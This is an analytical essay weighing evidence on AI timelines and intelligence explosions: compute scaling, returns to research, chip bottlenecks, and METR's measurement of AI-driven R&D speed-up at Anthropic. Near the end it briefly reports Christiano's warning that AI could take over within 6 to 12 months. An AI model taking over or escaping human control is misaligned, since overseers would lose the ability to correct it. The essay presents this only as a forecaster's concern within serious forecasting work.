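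Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and now at METR, made the best-known forecast from computing power in 2020. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second has performed about 10^24 by about age thirty. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10^41. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, based on training a neural network about as large as the brain. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would rise. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Karnofsky relied on this work for his own estimates.

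Two years later, Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040. By then language models were already useful for programming, and she thought AI that sped up AI research might need less training than she had assumed in the report. The largest training runs have since used more than a hundred times the 10^24 operations in the childhood comparison without producing transformative AI, so that anchor was too low for the methods of the time. The 10^41 anchor is still far out of reach. Researchers could predict the growth of computing power fairly well, but Cotra had to guess how much would be enough, and her anchors were 17 orders of magnitude apart. METR measures what the models can do, so its trend doesn't depend on that guess, but forecasters who use it still have to guess how long a horizon transformative AI would need.

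### What a straight line can support

On a logarithmic chart, a straight line means growth by the same percentage each year. If METR's line stays straight, AI will keep improving quickly, but no faster than it does now, so extending the line doesn't give a break from past rates. A break would require the line to bend upwards, or the horizon to pass a level at which something else changes, such as AI becoming able to carry out research projects without human help. The trend makes it more likely that AI will reach such a level soon, if one exists, but we can't tell from the trend whether one does.

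The trend is good evidence that fast progress will continue for the next year or two. The horizon has kept doubling since 2019 through changes of company, training method and task suite. There is no known reason for it to stop at a work week, and companies are still increasing the inputs.

The longer-term evidence also favours the capability version, and one can roughly estimate how strongly. Suppose the chance that AI could finish a week of skilled software work by 2026 was 50% if AGI arrives this century and 10% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which raises Davidson's 20% for AGI by 2100 to 56%. Both chances are guesses, but the ratio is unlikely to be close to 1, because almost any route to AGI involves first building AI that can do long technical tasks, and many scenarios without AGI never produce such AI. For AGI by 2036, the same ratio raises his 8% to 30%. The right ratio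 for 2036 is probably higher, since if AGI is coming that soon, progress should already be very fast.

The evidence for the growth version is weaker, because AI's performance on software tasks is limited evidence of how it would perform on building sites or in hospitals and factories. If the probability of AGI is 56%, and AGI has an even chance of leading to explosive growth, as assumed earlier, the probability of the growth version is 28%.

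### How long the inputs can keep growing

Training compute can't keep growing four- or fivefold a year for long. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined four possible limits: electricity, chip production, training data, and the delays that arise when very many chips work together. They concluded that companies could probably carry out training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Electricity was the tightest limit, since a run of that size would need several gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. On this analysis, physical limits need not slow AI down before about 2030, but keeping up the same pace through the 2030s would require much more power and many more chip factories.

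Money is likely to become a limit too. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) finds that the cost of the most expensive training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projects that it will pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a single run would cost $1 trillion around 2035, and by 2039 it would cost more than the United States now produces in a year. Companies could pay for this only if AI had already made the economy far larger. A forecast that extends the compute trend into the late 2030s therefore assumes something close to the growth version, so it can't be evidence for that version.

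If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of almost 13-fold. If the horizon continued to depend on effective compute as it does now, its doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 9. That is slower than the average for 2019 to 2025, but it would still lengthen the horizon 2.5-fold each year. The slowdown would probably be worse in practice, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms and could not expand their experiments as quickly. However, a gradual slowdown is more plausible than a sudden stop, since companies can still build power stations and buy better chips.

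At the current pace, the horizon for test tasks would pass a year in 2028, well before the physical limits that Sevilla and colleagues describe. At the slower pace, and starting from the shorter horizon for real work, AI would still be limited to month-long projects in 2030, when growth in the inputs might be slowing. Further progress would then depend much more on better algorithms, and on whether AI could find them faster than people do.

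## Whether AI that improves AI would keep accelerating

If AI took over the search for better algorithms, progress might speed up even without new chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best-known case for this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI that can do every task in AI research, from choosing questions to training the next system, and work out whether better software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion if the number of chips stayed fixed.

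Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and more researchers find the next improvement sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each advance takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

The AI workforce would be large from the start. In 2025, the chips that trained a leading system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected many millions within a few years. The first copies might be slow. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand experts. But the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, so this handicap would shrink quickly. Eth and Davidson guessed that the doubling time would fall to a month or two once AI did all the research.

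### Why the threshold is 1

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose r is 1.2. To double efficiency, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, so each doubling takes 78% more research than the one before. But the previous doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. They therefore finish in 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 of the time. In general,

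time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At an r of 1, twice the workforce does twice the work and the pace stays constant. At 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last and takes 1.19 times as long. The last column of this table assumes that the first doubling takes two months:

| r | Each doubling's time, relative to the last | Sum of all doubling times, relative to the first | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
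|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | no limit | 170 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | no limit | 4 years |
| 1 | 1 | no limit | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 9.2 | 13 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 | 7 months |

If r stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about a year and a half, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall towards zero as AI approaches the best possible software for its chips. They see no reason for that limit to be just above human level, because training the first automated researchers will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood.

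The capability version of the claim could come true even if r is somewhat below the threshold of 1, because AI research that was gradually slowing down could still carry AI well past human experts. A thousandfold gain would take about a year at an r of 1.2 and four years at 0.8, compared with five years at the pace of 2025. At an r of 0.5, however, the fourth doubling alone would take 16 months.

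All of this assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period when some tasks still need people. It separates improvements that let a chip do more research from improvements that shrink the share of tasks only people can do. In this model, the slowest tasks limit overall progress, so cheaper AI labour eventually stops helping unless AI also takes over more of the tasks.

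### Estimating r

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which they approximate by the number of researchers. For algorithms in general, efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, but they have little confidence in this estimate.

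Within AI, progress has varied widely by field. According to OpenAI, the computation needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Over shorter periods, it halved every 4 to 6 months for translation, every 4 months for the board game Go, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. Eth and Davidson rely most on the halving time for language models, about 8 months, because they have more data on these models and consider them the most likely basis for automated research.

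These figures leave out many gains from better prompts and tools, faster models and new abilities. Eth and Davidson make two corrections for these gains, each of which could raise r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. Such a value would not be unusual for computing. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for the chips used in AI, though both estimates may be too high.

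The number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort, because researchers also had a fast-growing supply of chips for their experiments. If the chips account for much of the progress, that progress took more effort than the headcount suggests, and r is lower. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count computing power as well as staff. Both have grown roughly threefold a year, and so has the efficiency of algorithms, which puts r at about 1. They had no data on how much companies spend on AI's own research labour, so they assumed that this spending was still too small to matter.

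An r of 1 is exactly at the threshold, and the measurements aren't good enough to show which side is right. Other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for everything that goes into a model. Assuming the same growth in research effort, those estimates imply that r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

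### Whether ideas can replace experiments

Researchers usually have to test a promising AI idea on chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI systems doing research may have to share the experiments that a few thousand people used to run. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson halve their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1, so their figures imply roughly even odds of acceleration once AI does all the research. They call an explosion under those conditions "at least decently likely".

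If the odds at that stage are even, the whole sequence is much less likely. Redwood Research puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, so the chance of automation by then followed by a software-driven explosion would be just under 15%. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because r is more likely to be above 1 if automation comes early, while there are still many improvements to find.

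Eth and Davidson reply to the objection about chips that more efficient software also reduces the computing power experiments need. They add that companies can run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts.

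In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have set it off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

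Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But the leading models were also getting larger, so an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. When they allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

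The data can't show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs that year. An error that stayed the same every year wouldn't change the results. But Whitfill and Wu point out that if the ratio changed over the decade, the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong.

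The disagreement depends on which models researchers need to experiment on. If algorithms become a hundred times as efficient, an experiment on last year's model takes a hundredth as much computing power. But a company will probably also use the new algorithms to train a far more powerful model. If researchers have to test their ideas on models of that size, they can run no more experiments than before. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, which suggests that better software may need more chips to be useful. But companies that expected more chips every year had little reason to look for algorithms that would work without additional chips.

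### AI's choice of experiments

A more direct test is to give AI and human experts the same chip and compare what they achieve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI model being tested only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI system wrote and ran the code in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

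Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. This supports Eth and Davidson's reply, since good judgement partly substituted for extra chips. GPT-4 had scored only 0.03 on the same scale. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

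But the quality of the models' final results improved with no significant change in pace. Measured against the experts' results, what the models produced with the full 40 hours doubled in quality every 14.6 months over the whole period. AI now reaches good solutions much faster, which is valuable because a company can use the saved chip time on other problems, but an intelligence explosion also requires a long supply of better solutions.

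Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the AI models' final submissions for new ideas. None contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The results therefore don't show that AI is less inventive than people, but they leave open whether AI could keep making progress when familiar methods run out.

The tasks were easier than real research in some ways, because they came with fast, accurate scoring and someone else had already chosen the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. The comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores, but the drop suggests how much AI benefits from clear feedback.

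Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Lifland, Kokotajlo and others. The probability that improving research judgement would be enough for a singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They rightly call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that a trend less than a year old, measured on single chips, applies to research on very large numbers of chips. AI companies were also adding computing power over that period, so the trend can't show how fast AI's judgement would improve if hardware stayed fixed.

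### How short each cycle can get

Even AI researchers with excellent judgement would have to wait for the next model to finish training, which can take months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. It could then shorten the next training run in the same way.

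The philosopher Toby Ord examined how far this acceleration can go in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most growth equations treat progress as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately speeding up the next. In practice, AI improves in steps, and each round of improvement takes time, which Ord calls the generation time.

Suppose each cycle takes six months and squares some measure of AI's ability. A score of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This is faster than exponential growth, but the score is still finite at every date because only a limited number of cycles fit into any period. For the score to become infinite by a finite date, AI would have to complete infinitely many cycles before then, so the cycles would have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. Cycles that halve in length each time would meet this condition.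 Cycles of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit.

An r above 1 does not guarantee this, because the time it takes to double efficiency can shrink towards zero while each cycle stays the same length, if each cycle brings more doublings than the last. Ord thinks growth faster than exponential is much easier to achieve than growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, and that cycles are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. An AI system might rewrite its own prompts in seconds, but the gains from that alone would soon run out. Better training methods take months, and new machinery for making chips can take decades. Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI brought research up to machine speed, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off.

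This is a good argument against a mathematical singularity, but it barely lowers the probability of the capability version, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. As Ord points out, if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Naam's case and the best reply

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain that pace. If steady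 progress requires research effort to triple every year, AI that triples it may only replace the growth in staff and chips that companies can no longer afford.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, the group behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper. In that model, when r is 1, the loop sustains itself if doubling the efficiency of algorithms also doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15% to sustain the loop. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as its staff estimated, each point raised research effort by only 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the actual increase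 per point is probably even further below 15%.

Another method in their paper gives a result close to Naam's. Estimates from 2023 imply that one extra point on the index makes a given amount of AI labour about 15–30% more valuable. To get the effect on all research, multiply that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. If the share is a tenth, each point raises research effort by only 1.5–3%, which is 5 to 10 times too little for the loop to sustain itself. Even if each point made AI labour 30% more valuable, the share would have to be half. AI companies don't publish this share, but Naam's figure is a reasonable estimate of how strong the loop was in 2026.

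The best reply is that the loop gets stronger as AI does more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A loop that is now 5 or 10 times too weak could therefore reach the threshold much sooner than those multiples suggest. Ord cautions more generally that measurements over a limited range are some evidence but can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, which depends on how the loop's strength changes at much higher levels of capability.

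This reply is convincing about the direction of change, but the chip constraint limits how far it can go. If experiments keep taking most of the budget, the cost of running AI may never reach half of it, though with an r of 2, a quarter would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their calibration very loose.

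Acceleration could also be confined to some kinds of work. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. AI that improves only such programs would cause a short burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks with easily checked answers, such as software and mathematics, than for AI's abilities in general. That would not be enough for the capability version, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks, unless AI that was superhuman at improving algorithms also found ways to learn the other tasks.

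## The speed-up measured at Anthropic in 2026

Naam had to judge the feedback loop from outside, because AI companies publish little about how they do research. METR got a closer look at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

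### What METR saw and measured

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it studied, which also includes scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the internal systems or the unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its AI, mostly for data analysis. One member of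 METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If every doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points, gaining points twice as fast takes twice as many doublings a year. Effective compute that used to grow almost 13-fold a year would then be growing about 160-fold.

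The estimate depends on the models and methods used. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses. According to Mowshowitz, recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. It falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR settled on "about twice" and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

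Like the time horizon, the index covers mostly well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on many of the benchmarks. METR also mentions that the old pace may have been unusually slow. That seems less likely, because Epoch AI's index had already sped up in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. Those models arrived during METR's comparison period, so they can't fully explain a further doubling unless the returns to training them also improved.

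### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example of progress from other causes in the first half of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was a large jump over earlier models, but Anthropic said the advances behind it came without significant help from AI. The article suggests the model may simply have been larger than its predecessors. AI's share of the whole year's acceleration is therefore probably below 80%.

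Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's two guesses into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. This is a fair reading. If the effects of different causes multiply, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15. If the effects add up instead, AI's factor is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1), or 1.8. Within METR's range, however, the result can be much smaller or larger:

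| Overall speed-up | AI's part if its share is 80% | AI's part if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 times | 1.14 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.31 times | 1.18 times |
| 2 times | 1.74 times | 1.41 times |
| 3 times | 2.41 times | 1.73 times |

The public can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see the analysis behind that finding either. Even the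 full evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgement. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey and for counting a missing answer as a negative one. It also questioned the August report, in which Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already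 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What a doubling requires of researchers

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this report or see the redacted evidence, estimated that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. The figure of three assumes that training compute and better algorithms each contribute half of normal progress, and that compute keeps growing at its old pace, so the new total is 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

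Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments stays on its old path, the researchers' contribution has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to 10 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that at 4 times, Anthropic would be indifferent between having AI and having employees who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

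Anthropic's staff have reported a 12-fold speed-up, close to Cotra's 10. But these reports come from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji, and METR treats them as very loose evidence. People who use AI also take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so they can be much faster without producing much more of value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

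Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated how far AI had automated the work. This makes the measurement easy to repeat, but errors in the models' judgement could skew every rating in the same direction.

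If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach half in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. The share could also follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds that Claude leads a piece of work grow by a constant factor each month. Those odds rose about 35-fold between February and August, so on this curve the share would have passed half in October 2026 and would reach 90% in February 2027. However, these figures measure how much of the work Claude leads, not how much it contributes to progress. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

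### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to, drew the most dramatic conclusion. In April 2025, it published *AI 2027*, a scenario with an intelligence explosion in 2027. The group later pushed its forecasts back. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. This means AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world without it. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would also be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is the capability version of the claim.

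The group's model simulates the feedback loop in which AI first takes over programming and then the judgement about which experiments to run, which the forecasters call research taste. Both steps speed up the research that produces the next AI. To estimate how close AI was to automating programming, the group had come to use AI companies' revenue, a rough guide to how much useful work AI does, alongside the time horizon and the speed-up of programmers.

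The model did not predict METR's result. Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. To update the forecast, the group kept only the simulations that matched 1.7, and also extended several trends without the full model:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
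| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least reliable. It comes from a small minority of simulations, in a model that had just failed an important test, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why it failed. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. Filtering also assumes the 1.7-fold speed-up is real, although METR's estimate is very uncertain. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report such a speed-up if it was real as if it wasn't. Someone who initially gave the speed-up a 4% chance of being real should then raise that to 29%, which means it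 would still probably not be real.

The four simple trends don't depend on that model, and they all give dates in 2027 or 2028. But they all rely on measurements from the past year or two, mostly from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Three of them also leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

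These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland and colleagues want a slowdown, and Dario Amodei has called for one. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent AI from beating top experts in 2027, the 35–65% range would become 26–49%. A substantial chance of a slowdown therefore puts most of the group's range below one half.

### Tadepalli's objections

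Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in a commentary, but changed his mind within weeks. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR measured only progress towards automating AI research. Many people with later forecasts expect the difficulty to come afterwards, when AI has to learn work outside AI research. That may require data from other fields, or skills that no automatic test can score. METR's November test of judgement, in which models failed to design useful experiments, suggests that such skills still lag. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, and an even chance of then leading to AI that beats experts at everything by the end of that year, the capability version has only a 30% chance by that date.

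Tadepalli's most important objection is about chips. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. He works with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If experimental compute is twice its normal level, software progress is 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. Overall progress is 1.24 times as fast, because it also depends on training compute, which does not change. Tadepalli thinks extra compute is very likely, because researchers can make good use of more experiments when AI has made them more productive, and it would be strange for Anthropic to refuse them the compute.

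*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half if experimental compute rises in proportion to the speed-up of researchers. In the formula, when labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect. If the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI is this combined effect, AI labour caused 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, of the acceleration, and AI's part of a doubling is a factor of 1.36 instead of 1.74.

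A forecast needs to separate AI's direct contribution to the speed-up from that of extra computing power, even if AI made the extra computing power worth buying. Better software can multiply the AI workforce on existing chips, but Anthropic has to pay for additional chips and find somewhere to run them. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That growth could have funded many more experiments, but the total presumably includes the cost of serving customers, so it can't confirm that experimental compute grew faster than before.

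Tadepalli also doubts that researchers have sped up as much as Cotra's calculation requires. He had earlier assumed a sevenfold speed-up, enough to make overall progress 1.6 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, sevenfold labour multiplies research output by 7^0.55, or 2.9, and losing 91% of a company's experimental compute would cancel that gain. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would give up that much compute in exchange for the AI's help. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up only 30% of the team's computing power to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 for researchers and 1.10–1.12 for progress overall.

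That comparison understates the total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, and Anthropic may be getting more from AI than OpenAI is. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher. But the comparison is a better survey question than asking people how many times faster they work, because respondents have to consider what they would give up.

His other evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up in public releases. If internal AI were the main cause of progress, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. Those companies may still be ahead on unreleased models, so Google's catching up counts only modestly against METR's estimate. It would also fit Tadepalli's account if Google's large supply of chips had made up for weaker AI assistance.

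### How other forecasters reacted

Few people had predicted a doubling this early. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study published by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz himself was unsurprised, and he points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's November report.

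In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson moves strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. He now thinks that better AI adds much more research labour than he had thought, that extra labour adds more to total research effort, and that research effort improves AI slightly more. But he still thinks that a shortage of experimental compute could slow progress later, and that some algorithms may only work at larger scales of training. He concludes that things "could go either way". He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without a self-sustaining explosion.

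Davidson infers from METR's doubling that a shortage of experiments can't be as severe as some economists believe, because labour sped up while computing power did not. This would count against Whitfill and Wu's estimate that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. But the inference fails if experimental compute also grew unusually fast, as Tadepalli suspects. Figures on Anthropic's experimental compute would therefore help settle how much AI contributed and whether the acceleration can continue without more chips.

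Paul Christiano, who had defended the smooth growth curve against Garfinkel, now expects very rapid progress very soon. In Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a summary of these reactions, Christiano warns that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that many people are sceptical.

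### What METR's findings add to each version

For the capability version, METR's report is stronger evidence than another rise in test scores, because it suggests that the feedback loop has started to work. Part of this evidence overlaps with the trend in time horizons, and most of the new information is about the cause of the speed-up, which Anthropic redacted and Tadepalli disputes. A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 for AGI therefore seems reasonable. It would raise the 30% estimate for 2036 to between 46% and 56%, and the 56% estimate for 2100 to between 72% and 79%. Even odds by the end of 2027 would require trusting METR's central guess and assuming that the trend continues unbroken and that progress spreads quickly from AI research to everything else.

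The higher probability of AGI makes the impact version more likely, and Anthropic's observations of its own work support it a little. If AI can go from leading almost none of a company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months, some skilled work could change much faster than it did with electricity or computers. But Anthropic's employees build the AI they use and know how to get the most from it, so few other workplaces will change as quickly.

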